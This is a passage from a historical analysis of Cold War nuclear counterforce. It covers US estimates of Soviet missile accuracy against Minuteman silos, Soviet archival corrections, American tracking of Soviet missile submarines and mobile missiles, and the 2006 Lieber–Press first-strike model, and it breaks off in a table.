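| Forecast | Effect of a Soviet attack on American silo missiles |
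|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office, January 1978 | 40 to 60 percent destroyed by the existing generation of Soviet missiles; over 90 percent by the mid-to-late 1980s if the CEP fell to about 180 metres |
| 1978 NIE | No more than about 17 of 1,000 surviving by 1988 |
| 1981 NIE | 75 to 80 percent destroyed "today"; about 90 percent by the mid-1980s |

The 1978 NIE made very strong assumptions about the attacker. Missiles that were perfectly aimed but only 85 percent reliable would leave more than 17 silos intact, unless the attacker could replace the failed missiles.

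The same NIE projected that about 670 of 1,250 Soviet silo missiles would survive an equivalent American attack in 1988. Nitze's argument about leftover forces now appeared in an official document, as the contrast between 670 and 17.

The Congressional Budget Office took more account of chance. It found that even if Soviet missiles became as accurate as its worst case assumed, there was a 5 percent chance that an attack would destroy only 75 percent of the American force, leaving 250 missiles instead of 100. It concluded that no Soviet leader could count on leaving only 100.

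### From empty silos to a president who gives way

The people who feared the window used an argument with several steps to explain why a country with hundreds of missiles at sea would still be in serious trouble.

The Soviet Union would first attack missile silos, bomber bases and submarine ports while sparing American cities. The president would still have the bombers on alert and the submarines at sea, but the submarines' missiles could not destroy Soviet silos. James Schlesinger, defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, complained for this reason that the Poseidon submarine missile was "not a very good weapon", according to the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history. The president could still attack Soviet cities, but Soviet missiles held in reserve would then destroy American ones. So the president might decide to do nothing. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age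 of Detente*, an article about Schlesinger's policies, describes this outcome as "in effect acquiescing to the aggression".

Nitze thought such an attack unlikely. *The Nitze Scenario* says he considered the chance of an American surrender extraordinarily slim. He worried about crises that stopped short of an attack. If leaders on both sides could see how a nuclear exchange would end, he thought, the Soviet Union would take more risks and the United States would at some point have to back down, as the Soviets had done over Cuba in 1962. The danger would be greatest between the early 1980s, when accurate Soviet missiles were due, and the mid-to-late 1980s, when new American missiles would be ready. He later saw the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as an example of what he had warned about.

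Critics attacked nearly every step of this argument at the time. The Congressional Budget Office pointed out that submarines carried about half of American strategic warheads, and bombers about half of the total explosive power, adjusted for the area each weapon could destroy. It expected the submarines at sea and the bombers on alert to remain survivable for the foreseeable future. An NIE of December 1980 largely agreed, finding that the submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70 percent of Soviet economic value without help from the ICBMs. This doesn't strictly contradict Nitze's 4.5 percent, which refers to population rather than industry. But no Soviet government could have dismissed the loss of most of its economy, even if its population had been in shelters.

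The president would also have had choices other than attacking cities or giving in. The Budget Office noted that, even without any ICBMs, the United States would have enough weapons to attack Soviet conventional forces or isolated economic targets and still threaten Soviet cities with the rest.

Richard Garwin questioned whether a country would see an attack on its silos as limited. In a paper printed by the Joint Committee on Defense Production, he recalled that Schlesinger had told Congress in 1974 that one such attack might kill about 800,000 Americans. Later government studies, which assumed an attack heavy enough to be militarily useful, estimated 3.5 to 22 million deaths. A president who had just lost several million citizens would be unlikely to feel that the Soviet Union had spared the population.

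Garwin also argued that the silos could be protected cheaply. He reasoned that an accurate warhead would need a contact fuze in its nose, because the United States could jam a radar fuze and other types could not measure height accurately enough. He proposed surrounding each silo with rows of thin steel rods standing about five feet above the ground. A warhead arriving at several times the speed of sound would probably hit a rod and break up before it could explode. The steel would cost about $60,000 per silo. Garwin admitted that an attacker could clear the rods with earlier explosions, and nobody seems to have tried the idea. He was surprised that the Pentagon showed so little interest in cheap defences when it was so worried about Minuteman.

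Another objection was that the Soviet Union might not see a window of vulnerability. According to an article from around 1980 in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the theory was entirely Western and nobody could cite a Soviet authority for it. The article suggested that Soviet planners would worry that the Minuteman force might launch before Soviet warheads arrived, and would worry even more about the planned MX missile.

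The leverage argument is the hardest part to test because it depends on what leaders believed. If American presidents thought their silos were vulnerable, they might have given way in a crisis even though Soviet missiles were not good enough to destroy them. The forecast would then have helped to cause the weakness it predicted. The Soviet side of the argument is weaker, since Soviet planners had their own test results and knew how accurate their missiles were. Afghanistan doesn't settle the question, because it was a poor neighbour of the Soviet Union that the United States was never likely to defend with nuclear weapons.

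### What the Soviet papers show

Vitalii Kataev was a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party from 1974 to 1990. He kept copies of official documents and his own notes on missile programmes, and these papers are now at the Hoover Institution at Stanford. Podvig used them to check the American estimates.

The table compares the two accounts of missile accuracy. The shares of silos destroyed come from the standard formulas. The calculation assumes two 400-kiloton warheads on each silo, 85 percent reliability, silos hardened to 1,500 psi, and an attack using only warheads of the generation shown.

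| Soviet missiles | American estimate of CEP | CEP in the Soviet papers | Silos destroyed, American estimate | Silos destroyed, Soviet papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MIRVed generation, from 1974 | 470 metres, later 400 | 650 to 700 metres | 40 to 50% | 21 to 24% |
| Improved versions, tested from October 1977 | 220 to 280 metres | 350 to 430 metres | 74 to 87% | 45 to 59% |

American analysts were right that Soviet accuracy was improving quickly, as the CEP fell by about 40 percent between the two generations. But they credited the second generation with an accuracy that Soviet missiles reached only in 1988, when a new version of the SS-18 and the new SS-24 entered service with CEPs of about 220 metres. The Soviet leadership did not decide to develop those two missiles until 1983.

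Podvig then recalculated the damage Soviet missiles could have done to the Minuteman silos each year, using the force the Soviet Union actually had. He found that by 1991 this force had barely reached the capability that the 1981 NIE attributed to it "today". The agencies' mid-1970s forecast of a serious threat in the mid-to-late 1980s was therefore a few years early, and the forecast that replaced it was about ten years early.

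The forecasts of Soviet warhead numbers were also too high. In 1974 the agencies projected between about 7,000 and 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. In 1981–82 they predicted about 10,000 by 1988, assuming the Soviet Union would not keep to the 1979 SALT II treaty. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Harold Brown projected 14,000 to 17,000 by 1990 without treaty limits. Podvig's figures for each type of missile add up to about 6,500 warheads in 1988 and about the same in 1990. By the early 1970s, Soviet planners had settled on a total of 6,200 to 6,500, and they roughly kept to it.

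The higher projections were not absurd, though. Before SALT II banned adding warheads to existing missiles, the Soviet Union had considered a version of the SS-18 with as many as 38 warheads. Podvig thinks the ban may have stopped this version, or that Soviet engineers may have realised it was impractical.

American analysts also overestimated the hardness of Soviet silos. Podvig cites American estimates of 5,000 psi and even 15,000 to 25,000 psi. According to the Kataev papers, only 24 percent of Soviet silos in 1979 could withstand 1,500 psi, and none was built to withstand more. Another 41 percent could withstand no more than 150 psi, and most of those only 30. Podvig calculates that about 300 Soviet ICBMs could have been used to retaliate after an American first strike in 1979, whereas the 1978 NIE had expected about 650 to survive. The comparison of leftover forces was therefore wrong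 for both sides, since it treated American silos as more vulnerable than they were and Soviet silos as less.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

The Soviet accuracy figures come from test flights of about 6,300 kilometres, from Baikonur in Kazakhstan to Kamchatka. In a war the missiles would have flown 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres. Missiles generally become less accurate with distance, so they would probably have been less accurate in a war than in the tests. Podvig could not correct for this because the details of the tests are missing.

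Soviet engineers recorded a "maximum error", which Podvig divided by 2.3 to get the CEP. If he misread their definition, every figure in his list would shift. The one available check is a plot of where individual warheads landed in tests of the improved SS-17. It gives a CEP of about 400 metres, in line with the converted figures.

Podvig's estimate of how many silos would have survived comes from his own simple model, which treats every Minuteman silo as destroyed at 1,500 psi, assumes 85 percent reliability and ignores fratricide. Ignoring fratricide favours the attacker, and so does the hardness figure, since most American estimates allowed for silos of up to 2,000 psi. But Podvig acknowledges that simple models tend to understate what an attacker can do. The best reason to trust the comparison is that his model agrees with the NIEs when he uses their assumptions about accuracy and yield,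 so the disagreement comes mainly from the missile data rather than the method.

The evidence on silo hardness is weaker. Other researchers worked out the American figures he cites from a NATO list of targets, and the agencies may have used different figures in 1978.

Podvig's conclusion that the Soviet force "never" had the capability to destroy most of the Minuteman force goes further than his results. If the Soviet force reached the level of the 1981 NIE in 1991, it could by then have destroyed about three-quarters of the Minuteman force. Even in the early 1980s, an attack using only the improved missiles might have destroyed about half. The papers do rule out the much larger threat that the NIEs described, at the time they described it.

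Soviet intentions are harder to establish from technical papers. American analysts inferred them largely from the scale of the build-up. Podvig attributes the build-up to a decision to have more warheads available for retaliation, which followed a fierce internal debate around 1970. He says the Soviet Union chose three different missiles largely to satisfy rival design bureaus and save money on silos. Much of the later spending went toward surviving an attack. The new missiles, for example, could be launched within about three minutes of a nuclear strike on their silos.

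The strongest single piece of evidence that the Soviet Union was not seeking a first-strike force is that it never deployed a warhead that could steer itself to its target by radar. The warhead would have made Soviet missiles much better at destroying silos. Soviet engineers flight-tested it between 1978 and 1980, but the government then shelved the project. Work on a successor began in 1984, and the Soviet Union never deployed that one either. A government determined to build a first-strike force would probably have pushed ahead. The interviews of the early 1990s in which senior Soviet officers denied seeking a first strike are weaker evidence, since retired officers had every reason to deny it.

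### How the scare ended and what it bought

The Pentagon first responded to the window of vulnerability with a plan similar to Nitze's 1976 idea. It would build 200 MX missiles and shuttle them among 5,000 shelters on 8,000 miles of special roads. Nevada and Utah, where the shelters would have gone, rejected the plan, according to von Hippel.

In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general and former national security adviser, settled the issue. According to Podvig's summary, its report found that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. The commission also recommended putting the MX into existing Minuteman silos. It assessed the American force as a whole, including the submarines and bombers that critics had been pointing to since the 1970s, so its conclusion did not depend on new information about Soviet missiles. Official figures still overstated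 those missiles' accuracy.

In 1985, according to a history of American intelligence that Podvig cites, analysts revised the estimated CEP of the SS-19 from 0.12 to 0.21 nautical miles, or from about 220 to about 390 metres. Under the same assumptions as before, that lowers the share of silos destroyed from about 87 to about 52 percent. The new CEP estimate falls in the middle of the range in the Kataev papers, which no American analyst could have seen in 1985. This agreement is the best outside support for Podvig's account. The agencies corrected the error themselves, but only after Congress and the Reagan administration had made most of the important decisions.

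By then the new weapons were well under way. The alarm had helped win support for the MX, the accurate Trident II submarine missile and eventually President Reagan's missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative. In 1978 the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that a mobile MX would add $25.2 billion to the cost of American strategic forces up to 2000, and the Trident II option $28.7 billion, in 1978 dollars. Members of the Committee on the Present Danger took senior security posts under Reagan and used them to press for the build-up.

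The Pentagon eventually put 50 MX missiles into Minuteman silos, although a silo holding ten warheads was an attractive target. Five years before the Scowcroft Commission, the Budget Office had warned that MX missiles could destroy over 90 percent of Soviet ICBMs in a first strike, which would give Soviet leaders a strong reason to attack the MX missiles early in a crisis. Von Hippel writes that the Pentagon adopted launch under attack for its silo missiles as an "interim" measure that is still in place.

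Trident II made more sense as an answer to Nitze, since it could destroy silos and was safe at sea. But it could also be used to attack silos first. The Soviet Union kept a much larger share of its payload on ICBMs than the United States did. Air & Space Forces Magazine had already pointed out that Minuteman and Titan carried only about 30 percent of the American payload, while the MX would threaten more than 70 percent of the Soviet Union's. Von Hippel concludes that the MX, deployed in 1986, and Trident II, deployed in 1990, opened a real window of vulnerability for Soviet silos. He describes the Soviet shift to mobile missiles as a response to this, though the main Soviet road-mobile programme had begun in 1977, before either American missile had flown.

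## American submarine tracking and Soviet fears for the second strike

In the 1970s, while American officials worried about their silos, the US Navy was following Soviet missile submarines across the Atlantic. According to Polmar and Moore, in *Cold War Strategic ASW*, even the Navy's top-secret documents did not mention these operations until late in the decade. The Navy released censored reports on two of the operations only in 2000. Civilian experts generally assumed that missile submarines were safe once they reached the open sea. Richard Garwin, who had doubted that anyone could confidently attack a thousand silos, also thought it inconceivable that a navy could secretly trail a whole fleet of submarines for long.

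Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green later argued that the experts had been too confident. Their *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) describes how the United States learned to find Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, and makes the fullest case that the Soviet second strike was less secure than it looked.

### From harbour to patrol area

The US Navy was most successful at following submarines of the Yankee class (a NATO name), which began going to sea in the late 1960s. Each carried 16 missiles with a range of roughly 1,600 nautical miles, so it had to cross most of the Atlantic before it could threaten American cities. Rule (2013), in *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS*, quotes a Russian history of the country's nuclear forces as saying that a Yankee averaged 12 to 14 knots and took 11 to 13 days to reach its patrol area, which works out at about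 3,700 nautical miles each way. The route ran through two gaps that the United States and its allies could watch, one between Norway's North Cape and Bear Island and the other between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom.

Tracking often began before a submarine left port. From the early 1960s, American satellites could spot submarines preparing for sea. Stations in Norway and Norwegian intelligence ships in the Barents Sea picked up Soviet electronic signals, and at least one of the ships carried a lot of American equipment. These sources gave the operators of the seabed listening system an idea of when to expect a submarine.

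SOSUS, the Sound Surveillance System, was a network of hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the ocean floor. Sound travels quickly near the surface, slows as the water gets colder with depth, and speeds up again further down as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the depth where they travel slowest, so noise can become trapped in a deep layer of water and travel very long distances with little loss of clarity. With enough signal processing to remove other noise, SOSUS could detect a submarine hundreds of miles away.

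SOSUS could not fix a Soviet submarine's exact position, but it gave patrol aircraft and attack submarines a rough area to search. An attack submarine, built to hunt ships and other submarines, then followed the target closely enough to hear its machinery but far enough back to avoid being heard. If the attack submarine lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the target again so that the attack submarine could resume following it.

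### Batfish and the Yankee

The attack submarine USS Batfish left Charleston, South Carolina, on 2 March 1978. In an interview published in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Ten years ago this would have gotten someone into trouble* (2009), Batfish's commander, Thomas Evans, said he had gone to the upper end of the Norwegian Sea to wait for the next Soviet missile submarine to come out of the Barents. Satellites and Norwegian intelligence had already indicated that a Yankee-class submarine would probably sail, and the SOSUS array off Norway detected it as it rounded the North Cape. Batfish, towing a 1,100-foot sonar array, made contact on 17 March.

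Batfish followed the Yankee for 51 hours and then lost it in a severe storm. A patrol aircraft flew from Iceland to search, and on 21 March Batfish regained firm contact between Iceland and the Faeroes. It then held the trail for 44 days without a break, the longest trail of a Yankee until then, according to Polmar and Moore. The Yankee covered 8,870 nautical miles and spent 19 days on alert, much of that time about 1,600 nautical miles from the American coast. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep*, Batfish travelled 10,369 miles to keep up with it, and the Soviet crew apparently never noticed.

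The Yankee's crew made the submarine easier to track. They came to periscope depth twice a day and turned on a rigid timetable to check for pursuers. They also used active sonar, which sends out loud pulses, every one to three hours on the way out and while on alert. Polmar and Moore call this sonar use highly unusual for a Yankee on patrol.

Batfish's success is not a fair sample of how easy trailing was, partly because the US Navy chose to release that report. But other evidence suggests that Yankees were generally easy to follow. According to the Russian history that Rule quotes, the Americans tracked them so effectively in the 1970s partly because the Yankees departed on a strict schedule. The Soviet Navy tried escorting them with attack submarines but stopped because the escorts were noisier than the Yankees and gave away their position. Long and Green report that in 1970 alone American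 submarines collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were trailing.

### From following to sinking

In a war, the trailing submarine would have tried to sink the Yankee as it released its first missiles. Under some proposals, the trailing submarine would have fired earlier, on hearing the missile tube covers open. If it had waited for a launch, some missiles would probably have escaped. American planners considered having surface ships shoot these down, but did not pursue the idea. In one test, a Terrier anti-aircraft missile failed to intercept an American Polaris missile launched from underwater.

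To disarm the Soviet Union at sea, the United States would have had to do this to every boat on patrol at nearly the same moment. As with silos, these chances multiply. With an independent 90 percent chance of sinking each of ten boats before it fired, the chance of sinking all ten would be about 35 percent. The real odds were probably worse. Polmar and Moore write that Soviet missile submarines periodically entered the Atlantic and Pacific undetected and American submarines sometimes lost the trail. Some Soviet boats hid their noise by sailing close to large merchant ships. When Polmar asked Evans about a crisis, Evans replied, "You bet they would change their tactics and procedures."

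The number of Soviet submarines at sea mattered as much as how well the Americans tracked them. The Soviet Navy normally kept only a small part of its submarine force at sea, whereas more than half of the American missile submarines were always on patrol. A surprise attack would therefore have caught most Soviet submarines in harbour, where nuclear missiles could destroy them without tracking. But the Soviet Navy planned to send many more to sea at once in a crisis, and the US Navy would then have needed many more attack submarines to follow them.

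### What Soviet leaders knew

From the late 1960s, John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, spied for the Soviet Union. He had extensive access to secret material and could supply details of American submarine operations, war plans, communications and SOSUS. Polmar and Moore write that the Soviets restructured their naval war plans based on his information and other intelligence. This is good evidence that Soviet naval leaders knew their submarines were under surveillance, but weaker evidence of how much danger they thought the submarines were in.

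Interviews with former Soviet planners show more directly what they feared. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, includes testimony from General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the Soviet General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and directed the writing of its main reference work on strategy. He told Hines in December 1990 that the General Staff of the 1970s thought the United States was ahead, and pulling further ahead, in missile accuracy and survivability, command and control, MIRVs and "naval strategic systems".

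This Soviet worry about an American lead in naval strategic systems is documented but broad. It could mean that Soviet submarines were easy to hunt, or simply that American missile submarines were better. The record of this conversation comes from notes, not a tape, and Hines and his colleagues admit that many of the Soviet officers they interviewed were uncomfortable with the questions. The National Security Archive's summary of the interviews, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, adds that the Soviets did not consider the nuclear balance stable even when they had more ICBMs than the United States. It also says they relied on large land-based missiles partly because geography made it hard for them to deploy submarines.

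Many claims about Soviet fear for the submarines come from Americans. Rear Admiral Sumner Shapiro, the director of naval intelligence in 1978, believed that spies' reports of American tracking made the Soviets realise their missile submarines were vulnerable. Smithsonian Magazine suggests that this realisation may have helped to end the Cold War, though that link is speculation. Shapiro was well placed to know what the US Navy could do, but he was also describing his own service's success.

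Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, tried to infer from American officials' public statements what the Soviets must have expected. Before 1965, the United States openly stated that in a war it would attack Soviet missile submarines to limit the damage they could do. It then officially dropped damage limitation in favour of assured destruction. But from 1970 to 1985 American officials kept describing Soviet efforts to protect these submarines from Western forces, and seldom said that such protection was unnecessary. The Carter administration denied any intention of hunting the submarines, but the government's arms control statement for the 1983 fiscal year no longer included the denial. Perse concluded that it was "logical and legitimate" for the Soviets to expect attacks on their submarines.

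This is only an inference, though a sensible one, about how a careful Soviet reader would have understood American policy. American analysts had misread the Soviet Navy before. Bradford Dismukes, who circulated Perse's study within the Navy, argues in CIMSEC's *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines* that the US Navy spent 30 years preparing to stop a campaign against Atlantic shipping that the Soviets never planned. He also says American intelligence was about eight years late in recognising that the Soviet Navy's task was to defend a reserve of missile submarines.

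Green and Long returned to the Soviet side in a 2017 article, *The MAD Who Wasn't There*. In his contribution to Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues' *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021), a set of reviews of Green's book, the political scientist Charles Glaser recommends the article for its account of Soviet concerns. Glaser helped develop the theory of the nuclear revolution, which Green attacks, but he accepts that some Soviet uncertainty about the country's future ability to retaliate was probably warranted. He thinks more research is needed on how vulnerable Soviet forces were from year to year, and how vulnerable Soviet officials believed them to be.

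### Lehman, Watkins and the Maritime Strategy

In May 1985 John Lehman, the secretary of the Navy, said that American attack submarines would go after Soviet missile submarines "in the first five minutes of the war". In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, the Navy's senior officer, published the Maritime Strategy, a plan for fighting a conventional war against the Soviet Union at sea.

Watkins described a campaign in three phases. American submarines and aircraft would push forward early and force Soviet submarines to fall back to protect the ones carrying missiles. American forces would then attack every kind of Soviet submarine, including the missile submarines. In the last phase the US Navy and its allies would try to finish destroying the Soviet fleets. Watkins expected that sinking missile submarines would shift the nuclear balance, make escalation less attractive to the Soviet Union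 and help end the war on favourable terms.

Under this plan, American forces would have sunk Soviet submarines one by one with conventional weapons, probably over days or weeks, and left Soviet silo missiles untouched, so it was not a plan for a disarming first strike. Soviet leaders would have had time to notice the losses and decide whether to use their remaining missiles before losing them too. Watkins thought the losses would discourage them from using nuclear weapons, but the losses might have encouraged it.

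The strategy suited the kind of war the Soviet General Staff had come to expect. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that in the early 1970s the General Staff thought a war in Europe would stay conventional for only hours or days, but that by 1980–81 it seriously expected that the whole war might stay conventional. A longer conventional war would give American submarines more time to hunt, so Soviet planners had good reason to worry about gradually losing submarines even if they did not expect a surprise nuclear attack.

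American officers disagreed about how easily they could carry out such a campaign. A 1985 U.S. Naval Institute essay claimed that American attack submarines could enter the defended Soviet waters "at will". Watkins had been more cautious in 1983, when he called the shallow, ice-covered seas off the Soviet coast "a beautiful place to hide".

The statements of 1985 and 1986 could not have prompted the main Soviet responses, which had begun years earlier. Dismukes wrote in his cover memorandum to Perse's study that Watkins's article had almost certainly not surprised the Soviets, who had probably spent the past 15 years taking whatever precautions they could.

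### Longer range, bastions and quieter boats

Soviet missile submarines gained the most security from a missile with a much longer range. Soviet engineers began work on it in the mid-1960s, before Walker started spying, and the first Delta-class submarine took it to sea in 1972. The missile could fly 4,210 nautical miles, more than two and a half times as far as the Yankee's, so a Delta could reach nearly all of the United States from Arctic waters or from the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan. It did not have to spend almost two weeks sailing past SOSUS to get within range, and some Deltas could threaten the United States from port.

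Close to home, the Soviets could protect the Deltas in bastions, defended sea areas where land-based aircraft, attack submarines and surface ships could keep the Americans out and where communications were easier. The US Navy's main advantages were much less useful there. The water was too shallow for sound to travel through the deep layer that SOSUS relied on, so even a fairly noisy Delta was hard to hear from far away. Under the ice, noise from moving ice and marine life interfered with sonar, and echoes and other effects disrupted the guidance of homing torpedoes. American aircraft and surface ships could hardly operate in the area. American Sturgeon-class attack submarines could work under ice, but the first 39 boats of the Los Angeles class that followed them lacked the equipment.

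The Deltas remained vulnerable even in the bastions. An American submarine could wait near a Soviet base and follow a Delta from the moment it left. According to Long and Green, the US Navy also used ships towing very long sonar arrays near the bastions, and listening devices that it could lay quickly as a temporary version of SOSUS. They also describe reports that American submarines tapped Soviet undersea cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, and that the taps revealed when and how Soviet submarines patrolled.

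But a submarine hunting in a bastion was itself in danger. An unnamed senior American intelligence official told Polmar that the Navy had expected to win overwhelmingly until new sources, available from the late 1970s, showed otherwise. There would have been "more holes in our submarines than we originally thought," the official said, and the Navy had to rewrite its war plan. This is one anonymous recollection from 1997, but it comes from the side that usually stressed American success.

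Soviet commanders sometimes sent Deltas on forward patrols outside the safer bastions. In testimony on the 1986 budget, the director of naval intelligence, Admiral John Butts, noted that these patrols shortened missile flight times but left the submarines more exposed to American forces. Soviet commanders would probably not have ordered them if they had thought that any boat outside the bastions was certain to be lost in a war.

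Quieter submarines arrived later than the longer-range missile and took years to spread through the fleet. *The Third Battle* (Cote 2000) dates the US Navy's "happy time" against Soviet submarines to 1960–80 and calls 1980–90 a period of "acoustic parity". The 1980 date fits the arrival of newer Soviet designs, including the large Typhoon-class missile submarine in 1981, but the Soviet Navy kept older, louder boats in service throughout the 1980s. Yankees were still patrolling the western Atlantic in October 1986, when one, K-219, sank near Bermuda after a missile-tube accident.

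Even an older boat could be hard to detect, though. In the same month, according to Polmar and Moore, USS Augusta was trailing a Soviet attack submarine in the North Atlantic when it reportedly collided with a Delta I it had not detected. Augusta suffered $2.7 million in damage. The Delta I, whose class had first gone to sea 14 years earlier, was only slightly damaged and continued its patrol.

### Topol and Perimeter

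The Soviet Union also put ICBMs on heavy trucks. It began developing the single-warhead Topol (the SS-25 to NATO) in 1977 and deployed it in 1985. Topol was a more direct response to the growing threat to Soviet silos than to the threat to submarines, but it gave the Soviet Union a second force that relied on hiding and might survive even if American submarines found the Deltas.

The United States quickly began looking for ways to destroy them. In July 1985 a presidential directive called for an urgent programme to attack targets that could move. According to a declassified National Security Agency history, the aim was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the mobile force.

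A photograph of a Topol was of little use once the missile had moved, but Long and Green explain that radio messages could give away its position, because a launcher normally travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards that communicated by radio. By listening for long enough, the Americans could also learn which sites and roads the missiles used. Satellites could locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres, so the United States would have had to hit a large area with several warheads before the missile moved again. A 1988 analysis found that new procedures could cut the time to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. The Reagan administration also paid for a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but the Cold War ended before it entered service.

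Even if the United States had met its own target, a quarter to a half of the mobile missiles would have survived, or 50 to 100 from a force of 200. Topol made the Soviet second strike considerably more secure, although Glaser points out that the Soviet Union had not deployed enough mobile missiles for its likely future needs and operated them in ways that made them easier to find.

Long and Green cite a claim that American signals intelligence once found a weakness that would have let the United States block orders from the Soviet high command to its missiles, submarines and aircraft. The Soviets apparently fixed it later. They also built Perimeter, a backup command system meant to ensure that surviving missiles received an order to fire. If an attack destroyed the normal chain of command, Perimeter would launch special rockets that broadcast firing orders as they flew over the country. Soviet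 engineers began work on it in 1974, and it entered service in 1985. Perimeter made killing the Soviet leadership a much less promising way to prevent retaliation, but could not protect the submarines and missiles that would have to carry out the orders.

### How much did tracking prove?

Long and Green argue that American intelligence was much better at finding Soviet weapons than most experts believed, and that this makes secure second-strike forces harder to build. They explicitly take no position on whether an American first strike would have disarmed the Soviet Union at any particular time.

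Part of their case is that experts had made the same mistake before. In the 1950s many strategists at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, thought the United States did not know where Soviet air bases were. But American intelligence had flown reconnaissance aircraft over Soviet territory and questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst who knew about this work, complained in 1960 that his colleagues had sometimes looked like "babes in the woods" in front of Air Force audiences. The comparison is a good reason to be wary of confident statements by people without access to secret information, but it doesn't show that submarines were as easy to find as air bases, which don't move.

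Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that in the 1980s the Navy could identify individual Soviet submarines, knew which were in port and had attack submarines following those at sea. He felt comfortable that the Navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice. By then the Soviet Union had Deltas and bastions, so if Jeremiah was right, those measures had not solved the problem in the Pacific. But he was describing peacetime tracking of a force that kept few boats at sea. He could not know how many the US Navy could still have followed once the Soviet Navy sent the rest out and began to defend them.

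The evidence on mobile missiles is weaker, largely because much of it remains secret. Censors removed the two pages on the subject from the National Security Agency's history. One of Long and Green's sources on the tracking of Soviet rail-mobile missiles is a Russian officer who was repeating Western press reports. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises their research but predicts that the experts they criticise will object to its frequent use of words such as "likely" and "could have".

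Glaser accepts that Soviet submarines were more vulnerable for much of the Cold War than the published literature suggested. His main reply is that they were most vulnerable when Soviet ICBMs were still highly survivable, so the United States could not have destroyed both.

Podvig's findings suggest that Glaser overestimates how well the silos would have survived an attack, but they support his conclusion. Even if the US Navy had sunk every Soviet submarine in 1979, the year after Batfish followed a Yankee, the 300 or so ICBMs that Podvig thinks would have survived would have been more than enough for a devastating retaliation.

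The Soviet Union's main problem was that its silos and submarines might become vulnerable at the same time. A 1972 study by the staff of the US National Security Council, which Glaser cites from Green's book, found that improvements to Minuteman could leave only 35 Soviet ICBMs after an American strike. If that had happened while Soviet submarines were still as easy to track as the Yankees, the Soviet Union could have lost most of its ability to retaliate. But by the time the MX and Trident II entered service, it had Delta submarines in the bastions and road-mobile Topol missiles.

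### Which boats, and in which years

The Soviet fear was best founded for the Yankees and much weaker as a claim about the whole nuclear force.

| Soviet force | Period | How justified was the fear? |
|---|---|---|
| Yankees on patrol near the United States | From the late 1960s, especially the 1970s | Well justified. The United States could probably have sunk many of them early in a war, though not reliably all of them before they fired. |
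| Deltas in the bastions | From 1972 | Partly justified. The US Navy could follow some and might have sunk many over a long conventional war, but there is little evidence that it could have sunk them all at once. |
| Submarines in port | Throughout | Justified for a surprise nuclear attack, but much less so after a crisis had given them time to leave. |
| Topol missiles | From 1985 | Weakly justified in the 1980s. The United States was still developing the means to find them and did not aim to destroy them all. |

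The Yankee submarines were most vulnerable in the 1970s because they were noisy, had to make long crossings and followed predictable routines. They remained at risk for as long as they patrolled near the United States. By the end of the decade, however, the Soviet Union did not have to depend on them, because it had Delta submarines that could stay in home waters and a large ICBM force that American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy completely.

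The late 1980s are harder to judge because Soviet submarines were quieter and better protected, but the United States was deploying missiles that were much better at destroying silos, and the Soviet Union still had relatively few mobile missiles. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States also used the START arms control talks to shift the nuclear balance in its favour, and that the 1991 treaty reflected the American idea of stability more than the Soviet one. Soviet planners had good reason by then to doubt that their forces would stay secure without more spending on mobile missiles and submarines, even though the United States could not yet have disarmed them.

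## The 2006 model of an American first strike on Russia

Russia's missile submarines and mobile missiles relied on hiding, but after 1991 the submarines spent most of their time in port and the mobile missiles probably left their garrisons less often. Lieber and Press based their 2006 primacy thesis on this decline and on steady improvements in American weapons. They presented the thesis in a short article in *Foreign Affairs* and a fuller one in *International Security*. To support it, they built a simple nuclear exchange model that calculated how many Russian long-range weapons would survive a surprise American attack.

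Lieber and Press modelled Russia because it was the hardest target. In a 2006 exchange of comments on Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, they wrote that they could not imagine a crisis with Russia in the near to medium term serious enough for nuclear threats. They believed the United States was improving its weapons mainly to confront China.

### The targets and the attack

The model starts with Russia's forces as Lieber and Press thought they might stand on an ordinary day in peacetime.

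| Russian force | Number | Position when the attack arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | 258 | Still in their silos |
| Mobile missiles | 291 | In 40 garrisons |
| Missile submarines | 9 | In port |
| Long-range bombers | 78 | On their airfields |

The United States then fires 2,890 warheads at 799 targets. Six or seven go to each silo, about 1,550 to 1,800 in total. The rest go to the garrisons, ports, airfields and other targets. Each warhead has an 80 percent chance of working.

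In the base case, the expected number of surviving Russian weapons was zero. Lieber and Press also ran three sensitivity cases to test how much the result depended on their figures, and it was zero in each. Submarines at a dock and bombers on a runway are easy to destroy once the attacker knows where they are, so the silos were the hardest part of the calculation.

### Why almost no silo survives

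If each warhead has an independent 20 percent chance of failing, and every warhead that works destroys its target, a silo survives only if all six warheads aimed at it fail. The probability of that is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 15,600, so the expected number of survivors among 258 silos is about 0.02. With two warheads per silo, the usual number in the calculations about Minuteman, about ten silos would survive.

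A real warhead may also work and still miss. The next table combines both kinds of failure and assumes six warheads per silo.

| Chance that each warhead fails to destroy its silo | Expected surviving silos | Chance that no silo survives |
|---|---|---|
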